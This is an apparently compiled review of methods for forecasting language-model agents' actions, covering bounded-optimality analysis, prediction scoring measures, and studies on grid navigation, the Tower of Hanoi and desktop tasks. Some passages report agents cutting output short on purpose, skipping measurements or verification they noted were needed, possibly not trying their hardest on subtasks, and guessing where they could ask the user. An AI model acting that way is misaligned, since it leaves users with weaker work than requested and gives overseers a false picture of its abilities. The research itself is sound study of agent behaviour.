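Here h is the history that results when the machine runs program P in a situation drawn from the adaptation environment. The analyst finds P* and runs it on the task of interest, and the actions P* takes are the forecast. The agent only has to run P*, which evolution, practice or training may have produced without the agent ever comparing alternatives.

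Howes, Lewis and Vera applied this in 2009 to an experiment in which people responded to a tone by speaking and to a pattern by pressing a button. Faster responses earned more money, but pressing the button before speaking lost money. An agent with perfect timing would press the button almost immediately after speaking. Because people's timing varies, a very short gap risks the wrong order, so the best program includes a short wait.

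Howes and colleagues worked out the best program for a machine that can choose only one response at a time and for one that can choose two at once. Researchers had often treated a slower second response as a sign that people choose one response at a time, but both programs slowed the second response, so the slowing alone can't show which limit people have. The one-at-a-time machine predicted people's actual timings significantly better. Over four experiments, its average predictions accounted for between 77% and 89% of the variation in the timing of the second response.

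### The adaptation environment

An agent may apply a program that worked well elsewhere to a task the program is unsuited to. Lewis and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known reasoning puzzle. Four cards show A, K, 7 and 2, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 7 on the other.

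The answer is A and 2, because only an A paired with something other than 7 can break the rule. Johnson-Laird and Wason reported in 1970 that just 4% of people chose those cards, while 46% chose A and 7.

In 1994 Oaksford and Chater proposed that people treat the puzzle like everyday questions about cause and effect, where both the cause and the effect are usually rare. To find out whether a rare food causes a rare illness, it makes sense to examine people who ate the food and people who have the illness. Examining healthy people is mostly a waste of time, because hardly any of them will have eaten the food.

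Lewis and colleagues restated this argument as a search for the best program. They scored each choice of cards by the information it would provide in two adaptation environments. A and 7 scored higher than A and 2 when each property applied to 10% of objects (36.4 versus 30.3), but A and 2 scored higher when each applied to 60% (86.3 versus 46.3). The predicted answer changed only because the past environment did, since the puzzle and the available choices stayed the same.

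The rare-property version predicts the most popular answer, but it also predicts that everyone will give it, and 33% of people turned over only the A instead. Lewis and colleagues suggest that some people may be less willing to spend time thinking and responding.

### Applying the inputs to a language-model agent

Lewis and colleagues wrote about people, but an analyst can fill in the same inputs for a language-model agent.

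| Input | For a language-model agent | Possible effect on its steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded machine | Context length, tools, token budget | Takes notes on a long task, or skips optional checks when tokens are short |
| Adaptation environment | Training data and training tasks | Runs the tests after every edit because this usually paid off in training |
| Utility function | What training rewarded, which may differ from what the user wants | Finishes early if training rewarded short answers |

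A developer can easily find some of the agent's limits, such as its context length and the tools in its harness. The training environment is much harder to describe, especially for outsiders, and it can produce habits strong enough to need separate treatment.

The analysis identifies the best program a neural network could run, but training does not compare every such program, so the trained model may fall well short of the best one. Lewis and colleagues regard this optimum as the limit of what a process of adaptation could reach. The optimum is a reasonable forecast for types of task on which developers have trained the model heavily, but a weaker one for tasks that training barely covered.

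The analyst must also decide what counts as the machine. Lewis and colleagues allow the machine's limits to include knowledge from earlier experience. For a trained language model, an analyst could treat poor arithmetic as a fixed limit and predict that the agent will use a calculator. But the agent may not use one if it lacks information about this weakness, so the analyst has to consider what information the agent has about its own limits.

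### Lookahead and deviation rate

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), proposes a more compact description of a language model's limits, made up of a lookahead depth and a deviation rate. The lookahead depth is the number of steps ahead that the model can evaluate correctly. The deviation rate is how often the model still fails to choose the best option it could find within that depth.

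Guo estimated the deviation rate on 500 game instances from GTBench, a set of tests of strategic reasoning. It was 12.7% for Claude 3 Opus, 15.7% for GPT-4, 20.7% for Llama 3 70B and 22.0% for Mixtral 8x22B. These figures include an allowance of 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points for changes in a model's preferences caused by the wording of the prompt.

Guo set the lookahead at two steps for all four models, so the figures compare only their deviation rates and do not show that any model plans two steps ahead. A deviation rate also does not predict which wrong move a model will make. All four models are much less capable than those of late 2026, and Guo expects the values to change with new versions.

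### Limits measured on parts of the task

Everitt and colleagues measured what models could do on separate parts of a task, then calculated how well the models would do on the whole task if they used those abilities fully. All four tasks involved three to five blocks.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the tallest two | Estimating the height of a block |
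| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Choose an arrangement as above, then build it | The same abilities, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, choose an arrangement and build it | All of the above |

Everitt and colleagues also added random errors and distractions to the two tasks that involved building an arrangement. Each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and the response had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

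For the information-gathering task, they first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors drawn from that record to the true heights of all the blocks, picked the two that seemed tallest and noted how tall the tower would really be. After 10,000 repetitions, the average showed what the model could achieve by measuring every block as carefully as it had measured one. Everitt and colleagues compared this with the model's actual result:

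goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

"Random" is the average result of choosing at random. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model's own towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with each number of blocks. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task, but the difference was within the margin of error.

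The main reason was that models took fewer readings of each block when measuring was only part of the task. In one combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but didn't. With an error of 10%, single readings would put a 9 cm block and an 8.5 cm block in the wrong order about 34% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each would reduce this to about 11%.

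By contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built arrangements about as well on the plan-and-execute task as they had when building was the only task. No model solved the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but these two came close to the limit set by their measured abilities. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build, but did no better than the other models on the plan-and-execute task.

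Everitt and colleagues checked whether long conversations had made the models less accurate. They led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation, and the results were generally better than when the models did the whole task on their own. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its information gathering, but it still fell far short of what it could achieve.

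The task analysis predicted the order of subgoals well. In the logs, models almost always treated measuring the blocks as the first step and working out how to stack them as the second. In the three tasks that involved choosing an arrangement, the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. A forecaster who relied on the separate tests would therefore have predicted the right order but too many readings.

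A forum post titled *GDM paper* notes that the method works only if a task divides cleanly into parts and results on the parts determine the result on the whole. Fixing an unfamiliar bug rarely divides so cleanly. Everitt and colleagues add that a model might not try its hardest on the separate parts either, which would make the calculation underestimate what it can do. The forum post also gives scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and above 70% for GPT-4, and argues that the tests are now too easy to distinguish better models.

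### Can limits explain anything?

A model that measures each block only once may be bad at judging how many readings it needs. It may also have learned in training to keep its work short, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. If so, taking one reading could be the best policy. Adding penalties or limits after seeing the behaviour therefore raises the same problem as inventing preferences. In the extreme case, a machine that can run only one program always runs the best program available to it.

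Lewis and colleagues accept that their framework "cannot be falsified" and can only be more or less useful. A particular set of limits can still be wrong, and they describe some safeguards against this. The analyst chooses the program that scores highest on the utility function, whether or not it matches the observed behaviour. Before treating the behaviour as evidence for a proposed limit, the analyst should also show that a forecast without that limit fails.

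Even with these safeguards, the analyst can adjust the size of a limit until the forecast fits. To prevent this, the analyst has to estimate the limits on one set of tasks and test them, unchanged, on another. Suppose an agent takes a 5-step route over a 7-step one 80% of the time. That gives β = 0.69, so the Boltzmann rule predicts the agent will choose 5 steps over 9 about 94% of the time. If it does so only 80% of the time, the forecast has failed. The analyst could make the rule fit the new pair of routes by lowering β to 0.35, but if β has to be refitted for every choice, it can't be used to predict choices the analyst hasn't yet observed.

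Some of the research on people meets this standard. In one of the experiments with tones and patterns, Howes and colleagues estimated each person's processing times from other data before predicting that person's responses. Their models accounted for a significant share of the differences between people. Oaksford and Chater's explanation of the card puzzle is weaker evidence, because they proposed their adaptation environment long after the typical answers were known.

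A fair test must also account for difficulty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose behaviour changed with task difficulty but remained stable when the researchers altered the environment without making the task harder. A limit estimated on easy tasks may therefore be wrong for hard ones, even if the agent has the same goal and tools.

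The block experiments are a partial test of this kind for language models, because Everitt and colleagues measured abilities on parts of a task and compared them with results on the whole task. The measured limits predicted those results well for building and poorly for measuring. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across all four tasks, so an analyst might be able to estimate a model's shortfall on one task and use it to correct a forecast for another. Everitt and colleagues did not try this, and they think it would take hundreds of tasks across tens of domains to show that their measure has predictive power.

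## How predictions are scored, and results where the best path is known

Researchers need to quantify how well an agent's behaviour matched a forecast. Some measures compare the agent's behaviour with an optimal policy, while others compare the forecaster's predictions with what the agent did. The two kinds of measure can give very different results for the same run.

### Four measures

Per-action accuracy is the share of an agent's actions that are optimal in the state where the agent took them:

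accuracy = (1/T) Σ_t 1[a_t ∈ A*(s_t)]

T is the number of actions in the run, a_t is the action at step t, and A*(s_t) is the set of optimal actions in s_t, the state at that step. The square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. If several actions are optimal, any of them counts as correct.

An agent can score 50% without making any progress if it repeatedly steps away from its goal and back again, because every step back towards the goal is optimal.

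Top-1 next-step accuracy scores the forecaster. It is the share of steps at which the agent took the action that the forecaster considered most likely:

top-1 = (1/T) Σ_t 1[a_t = argmax_a q(a | s_t)]

Here q(a | s) is the probability the forecaster gave to action a in state s. A correct forecast scores the same at 51% confidence as at 99%.

Cross-entropy takes the confidence into account. If the forecaster gave an action probability q, its surprise is −log₂ q bits. That is 0 bits for a certainty, 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 2 bits for 1/4. Cross-entropy is the average surprise per step, so lower is better:

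cross-entropy = −(1/T) Σ_t log₂ q(a_t | s_t)

An action that the forecaster gave zero probability has infinite surprise, so a forecaster who starts from an optimal policy has to reserve some probability for mistakes. Suppose there are four possible moves, and the forecaster puts 90% of the probability on the optimal policy and splits the other 10% evenly among all four moves. A wrong move then has a surprise of 5.3 bits, while a correct move has a surprise of 0.11 bits if it is the only optimal one.

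Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two whole policies. For the agent's policy P and the optimal policy Q in one state, let M be their average, (P + Q)/2. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ_a Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)]

The result is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they have no actions in common. Researchers usually estimate P by counting what the agent did in each state over several runs, then average the JSD over the states it visited.

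In the key-and-door puzzle, three paths tie for the shortest. A forecaster that splits probability evenly between the optimal actions at each step gives the path that starts right-right-up a probability of 1/4. An agent that takes this path makes no mistakes, but the forecaster's surprise is 2 bits, or 0.4 bits per step. The table gives all four measures for an agent that always takes the same path, assuming the forecaster guesses at random when two actions tie.

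| Path to the key | Per-action accuracy | Expected top-1 accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits per step) | Average JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-right-right | 100% | 90% | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Right-up-right | 100% | 80% | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Right-right-up | 100% | 80% | 0.4 | 0.12 |

The agent is perfect in every row, so the differences in the other columns come only from how it breaks ties. If an agent chooses between tied paths at random, even a forecaster who knows the exact odds will often be wrong. A faulty agent that walks into the same wall on every move has 0% accuracy, but a forecaster who has watched it before will predict every move correctly.

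### What a fair test needs

The analyst has to fix the list of steps, the probabilities and the rule for ties before the run. Estimates of the agent's mistake rate and limits need testing on tasks other than those used to make them. It is safer to hold out whole tasks than individual steps, because ten runs on the same grid often pass through the same squares, and a forecaster who has seen nine of them can predict most of the tenth by copying.

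The forecast also has to beat simple baselines. With four possible moves, a random guess is right 25% of the time and has a cross-entropy of 2 bits per step, so a forecast that scores above 2 bits is worse than guessing at random.

Always predicting the most frequent action is a harder baseline to beat. Every shortest path in the key-and-door puzzle has four moves to the right and one move up, so always predicting "right" gives a top-1 accuracy of 80% without any knowledge of keys or doors. This matches the task analysis on two of the three paths. Predicting that the agent will repeat its last action is correct for two or three of the four moves after the first.

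A single puzzle is too easy a test because always predicting "right" can score well on it. If half of the test grids were mirrored, with the key and door on the left, that guess would be correct only 40% of the time, while the task analysis would still score 80% to 90%.

### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues compared a language-model agent with an optimal policy on grid navigation in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. It received the whole grid as text, with a symbol for each wall, open square and goal, and chose one move at a time. The prompt told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

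The grids came in five sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities. Density runs from 0, an open grid, to 1, a maze with only one route between any two squares. For each combination of size and density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each, making 3,000 runs on 300 grids. They used A* search to find the optimal moves, and stopped any run that reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest path, to filter out cases where the agent was stuck moving back and forth.

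Per-action accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, averaged over all densities. It fell further as walls were added:

| Wall density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action accuracy | 100% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

Accuracy also fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. Beyond that, the estimates became noisy. Once Arghal and colleagues took size and density into account, distance mattered only on the larger grids.

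The random baseline also changes with density. On an open grid, two of the four moves are usually optimal, so random moves would score up to 50%. In a maze, only one move is optimal, so they would score 25%. The agent was therefore well above chance even in the mazes.

An analyst could turn these accuracies into a rough forecast by giving the optimal move in a maze a probability of 66.6% and splitting the rest evenly among the other three moves. The cross-entropy would be about 1.45 bits per step, compared with 2 bits for random guessing, so knowing the best path removes only a little over a quarter of the uncertainty. This result is slightly generous because the 66.6% comes from the same runs the forecast is scored on.

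The JSD between the agent's policy and the optimal policy increased with grid size and wall density. The agent also varied its moves in the same square more as size and density increased. Part of the increase in JSD with size could come from the small number of runs. If the agent visits a square only once, its estimated policy there puts all the probability on one move. If two moves are tied for best, this gives a JSD of 0.31 even when the agent is perfect. The increase with density is harder to explain this way, because denser grids have fewer ties.

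GPT-OSS-20B ran at its low reasoning setting because it otherwise did not finish reasoning on large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens. Some of its mistakes on hard grids may therefore come from too little reasoning.

#### Rotating and reflecting the grids

Arghal and colleagues then changed each grid without changing its difficulty, by reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, swapping its rows and columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to accuracy or any other measure. An analyst can therefore use the mistake rate measured on one set of grids to predict the rate on rotated copies.

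The result does not rule out habits in how the agent breaks ties. An agent that always moves sideways before moving up would have perfect accuracy on both the original and the rotated grid. Its average JSD could also be the same on both, because JSD measures how unevenly the agent chooses among tied moves, not which one it prefers. To find such a habit, a researcher would have to count how often the agent chose each direction at a tie.

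### Useful and useless keys

In another experiment, a locked door blocked the way to the goal and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, with a per-action accuracy of 98.7%. Accuracy was 98.6% on the way to the key, and 99.2% both on the way to the door and from the door to the goal.

The agent's order of subgoals matched the task analysis every time, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. No agent could have reached the goal without fetching the key, and the prompt included instructions to go to the key and then to the door. The high accuracy within each stage is more informative because the prompt did not specify which moves to make.

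Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key, which no longer had any use. This made the task simpler, but accuracy fell slightly to 97.2%. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs and picked up the key in 17%. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% were towards the key.

Fewer than 3% of moves were non-optimal, so only about 2% of all moves were mistakes toward the key. Some of these would have happened by chance. The effect on a forecast is larger for whole runs than for single moves. A forecaster who always predicted the optimal move would have been right about nearly every move, but missed a detour or an unnecessary pickup in about one run in six.

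The researchers suggest that the agent learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Another possible cause is the prompt, which included an explanation of how keys and doors work and a reminder to fetch the key before opening a door. Repeating the experiment without that reminder would help separate the two explanations.

A third grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the key. They also ran the grid without the key as a control, but do not report how often the agent took the same route, so it may have preferred that route even without the key.

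| Result | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Per-action accuracy | 76.0% | 74.3% |

With about 100 runs of each version, both differences could be due to chance. The preference for one route would also be of limited use to a forecaster. Assigning a 67.3% probability to the route with the key gives an average surprise of 0.91 bits, compared with 1 bit for assigning 50% to each route.

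### Reading the agent's internal map

A move that is wrong on the real grid might be right on the grid as the agent represents it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They then trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts what is in a square from these activations and the square's coordinates.

The probe was correct for about 70% to 75% of squares. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on 15×15 grids, but was poor at locating walls. The researchers combined its predictions into a map of each grid and worked out the optimal moves on that map.

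Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the real grid, so the real grid predicted moves better overall. The decoded map helped explain mistakes, because on average 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the map. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right.

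Arghal and colleagues also tried to predict the agent's moves directly from its activations. Before the agent had reasoned about the grid, their best probe predicted its next move with 41.5% accuracy. After reasoning, this rose to 66.5%, while the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. The activations seem to hold more information about the surroundings before reasoning and more about the next move afterwards.

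Longer plans were harder to recover. Using the activations from before reasoning, the probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about later moves, but far too little to predict the path reliably.

A probe can find information that the model does not use, so the researchers tested for this by replacing activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, but replacing them in every layer always did. It is therefore still unclear whether the agent uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

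### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a known shortest solution, which researchers can make as long as they like. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can move to the third peg only when all the others are on the middle peg. The player therefore has to move n − 1 disks to the middle, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves,

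M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. There is only one shortest solution, so the forecaster has no ties to guess.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each had to write the full list of moves without tools. The researchers checked that every move was legal and that the stack reached the third peg, but did not require the shortest solution.

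The models did well with a few disks, began to fail at seven or eight, and almost never succeeded with more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked reasoning abilities that generalise to harder problems.

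Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments. His main objections were:

- Some models stopped writing moves on purpose. One wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.
- The river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people share a small boat, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The researchers had counted failures on these impossible puzzles against the models.
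- Several models did very well with 15 disks when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves. He ran only a small number of trials.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that output limits could not explain the main result, because the first illegal move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, so the limit itself cannot explain failures at eight.

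The forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* criticises Shojaee and colleagues for overlooking simple explanations, such as small errors adding up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of perfectly solving an n-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, is p^(2^n − 1).

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solution at 99% per move | Perfect solution at 99.9% per move |
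|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that is equally reliable on every move would therefore appear to collapse suddenly between five and ten disks. With an error rate of 1% to 2.5% per move, the first mistake would come at around move 40 to 100 on average, close to what Shojaee and colleagues observed with eight and ten disks. Such errors would also explain why giving the models the algorithm didn't help, if they already knew the procedure and made mistakes in carrying it out.

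A constant error rate does not explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier in the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks than with 10. The length of the best path is also a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles. The model solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed a river crossing that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that it had seen few examples of larger river crossings in training.

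For a forecaster, the dispute is partly about what the agent has to produce. An agent that can run code will probably write a short program, in which case a forecast of 32,767 separate moves for 15 disks would be wrong from the first step. If the agent has to write out every move, the shortest solution is a good forecast until the first mistake.

### Playing one move at a time

In these experiments, the models had to keep track of the disks themselves. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 instead made one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. But they started failing at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once.

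The agents often got stuck in loops, returning to an earlier position and repeating the moves they had made from it. As the number of disks increased, their policies moved further from both the optimal policy and random choice. An agent in a loop is easy to predict from its recent moves, even though the optimal policy no longer predicts its behaviour well. A baseline that predicts the agent will repeat the move it last made from its current position could do better than the task analysis.

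Su and colleagues ran each model only once per puzzle, which can make random behaviour look non-random. Most positions in the Tower of Hanoi allow three moves. If an agent visits such a position once, its estimated policy has a JSD of 0.46 from random choice, even if the agent chose at random. The loops are better evidence that the behaviour was not random.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got a very different result by changing the harness. They made a separate model call for every move, with only the information needed for that move. The harness discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, such as bad formatting, and kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. The system completed the more than one million moves needed for 20 disks without an error.

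If each answer is correct with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the correct move with probability

p^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k]

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 970,000 moves, so the chance of a perfect run with 20 disks is about 34%. Raising k to 4 increases that chance to about 99%. The same model could follow the shortest path for about a hundred moves or for a million, depending on whether the harness uses voting.

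### Results from 2026

Voting works only if the model's errors vary from one attempt to the next. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this with newer models, including GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort. They gave the models the optimal strategy, banned tools and measured the error rate at each move.

In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were spread fairly evenly. With up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two rows of n coloured pieces in (n + 1)² − 1 moves, most moves had almost no errors but a few went wrong more than half the time. When the models made errors, they had usually chosen the right move but wrote out the new board incorrectly. On its hardest moves, o4-mini tended to leave a piece out of a long row of identical ones, whereas GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

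Voting cannot correct an error that the model makes on most attempts. Therefore, whenever separate attempts at a move disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the models write out eight moves at a time and took a vote among overlapping answers. With 13 pieces of each colour, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% to 76%.

The hard moves differed between models, so an analyst could not find them by studying the puzzle alone. But they were consistent within each model, so a forecaster could take the correct moves from the task analysis and use earlier runs to learn where a particular model is likely to go wrong.

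Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles, each at increasing levels of difficulty, again without tools. All six solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level but had the best results overall, answering about 80% correctly across all the puzzles. A model's general ability was therefore an unreliable guide to how far it would get on a particular puzzle.

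The checker rejected any answer in the wrong format, so some failures may be weak evidence of how well the models plan. For example, four of the six models failed even the easiest Sudoku.

Models also struggled with longer solutions in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) used simplified versions to test planning over many moves. Reasoning models did consistently worse when the solution needed more than 25 moves, and giving them planning software helped only modestly.

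The models in these studies are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which can probably go further before they fail, so the exact number of disks or moves will soon be out of date. Small errors will still add up over long tasks. Even a model that is 99.99% reliable on each move has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 moves without a mistake.

### What a small, fully visible world can show

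In a small world, a search program can find every optimal move, so a mismatch between the forecast and the agent's behaviour cannot come from an error in the analyst's plan. Researchers can measure how often an agent departs from the best path, and they can test what causes it to do so by changing one thing at a time, such as adding a useless key or rotating the grid.

Predicting an agent's moves on a grid avoids some of the hardest parts of forecasting, because the prompt states the goal, there are only a few possible actions, and the agent has the same information as the analyst. An agent fixing an unfamiliar bug has to find the fault, and may have dozens of reasonable commands to choose from at each step. High accuracy on a grid is weak evidence that an analyst could predict those choices.

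To make their grids more realistic, Arghal and colleagues hid every square until the agent came close enough to see it. GPT-OSS-20B backtracked unnecessarily, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already found. More reasoning did not eliminate these errors. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked and returned to known dead ends. The models' written reasoning focused on the current position and rarely referred to earlier moves.

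The researchers left hidden grids out of their main experiments because they could not tell whether the models lacked the ability or were not pursuing the goal. Whatever the cause, a forecast that assumed efficient exploration, in which a rational searcher remembers and avoids dead ends, would have been wrong about both models.

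## Results on coding, web and desktop tasks

Nobody can compute the best path for fixing an unfamiliar bug or tidying a real spreadsheet, so researchers have instead compared agents with the steps a person would take, estimates of the thinking each step requires, and patterns in the traces of earlier runs.

### Human reference paths

OSWorld is a set of 369 tasks on a real desktop, such as changing a browser setting or filling in a spreadsheet. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) wrote down the fewest steps they thought a person would need for each task. Most tasks come with a source, such as an answer on an online forum, and they translated its instructions into mouse and keyboard actions. They allowed common keyboard shortcuts but mostly avoided scripts. Two graduate students checked each other's work, and the team carried out every sequence of steps to confirm that it worked.

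The paths average 4.6 steps in the image editor GIMP and 13.6 in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc. Some groups of actions, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column, need only one look at the screen. Counting each such group as one step lowers the Calc average to 5.9.

Abhyankar and colleagues then scored the published runs of 16 agents. For each completed task, an agent receives

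credit = steps in the human path / steps the agent took

An agent that takes 10 steps on a 5-step task scores 0.5, and a failed task scores 0. Agent S2, an open-source agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5, completed 41.4% of the tasks but earned 28.2% of the possible credit. Its successful runs therefore averaged 68% efficiency, which means they took roughly 1.5 times as many steps as the human path. With grouped actions, they took about 2.4 times as many.

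The 2025 version of the paper reports that leading agents take 1.4 to 2.7 times the required steps, while the abstract of the 2026 version gives 2.7 to 4.3 times. The higher range seems to include a penalty for steps on failed tasks as well as extra steps on successful ones. In their slides, Abhyankar and colleagues also penalise Agent S2 for using many steps on tasks it failed, which lowers its score from 41.4% to 15.6%, or to 9.6% with grouped actions. Dividing 41.4 by those two scores gives 2.7 and 4.3.

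Many of the wasted steps came from loops, which accounted for 66% of the steps in tasks that failed after 50 or more steps. In one example from the slides, the agent plans to open a blue folder, clicks in the wrong place, notes the mistake, and then clicks there again. An analyst who looked only at the task would predict the first attempt to open the folder but not dozens of identical clicks. As with the loops in the Tower of Hanoi, the agent's recent actions are a better guide to what it will do next.

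The comparison with human paths covers only the number of steps. An agent could succeed by a different route of the same length and receive full credit. The results therefore show how efficient agents were, but not how often an analyst who knew the human path would have predicted their next action. The human path also may not be the shortest, since an agent that can write a script might finish a long spreadsheet task in one or two steps.

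These scores are now out of date. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026 and the best agent system at 90.2%. On the original OSWorld, people completed 72.36% of tasks and the best early model completed 12.24%, according to Steel.dev. The human figure is not directly comparable with the new scores, because XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, fixed more than 300 problems to produce the "Verified" version. The leaderboard ranks agents by success, so it does not show whether they now follow shorter paths.

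The hard cases are now longer tasks. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a newer benchmark of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld2.0* reports that agents lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives midway, guess when they could ask the user, and skip verification. It also reports that basic control of the screen is no longer the main cause of failure. An analyst would probably forecast a final check for a task this long, so skipping verification would make the forecast wrong as well as cause failures.

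### Difficulty from cognitive steps

Counting steps treats clicking "OK" and choosing between forty hotels as equally hard. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TaskSense*, instead estimate the thinking that comes before each action. They use eight types of cognitive step:

- orienting, which means working out the next subgoal;
- finding something on the screen;
- extracting information from text or images;
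- recalling something seen earlier;
- deciding between options;
- computing or comparing;
- creating new content;
- verifying that an action worked.

The estimated difficulty of an action is

D = M + Σ_j K_j I_j

M is the time needed to prepare the physical movement. For each cognitive step j, K_j is a base time for that type of step and I_j is its difficulty, which depends on the situation. For finding one of n elements on a screen, I_j is log(n + 1), so going from 3 elements to 15 doubles the difficulty.

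Yin and colleagues fitted the base times to data from six people doing 18 office tasks, with 2,360 steps in total. Language models listed the cognitive steps in each trace, and four researchers corrected the lists without seeing the timings. Computing had the largest base time, at 5.1 seconds. The base time for finding was 0.56 seconds, and for orienting it was almost zero.

The fitted model accounted for 46% of the variation in time per step and 69% of the variation in time per task. Counting steps alone, as if each took equally long, accounted for 40% of the variation in time per task. Without the researchers' corrections, the fitted model accounted for 28% of the variation in time per step.

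This prediction, like the one in the telephone company's trial, is about a known procedure, because the participants had memorised the method for each task and practised it on other data. The lists of cognitive steps came from finished traces, so an analyst would have to predict the actions before listing the steps for a new run.

Yin and colleagues then gave the same tasks to four agents: UI-TARS, Fellou, and Linux and Windows versions of a Claude 4 agent. They worked out the essential steps from the human traces and identified the cognitive step at which each error began.

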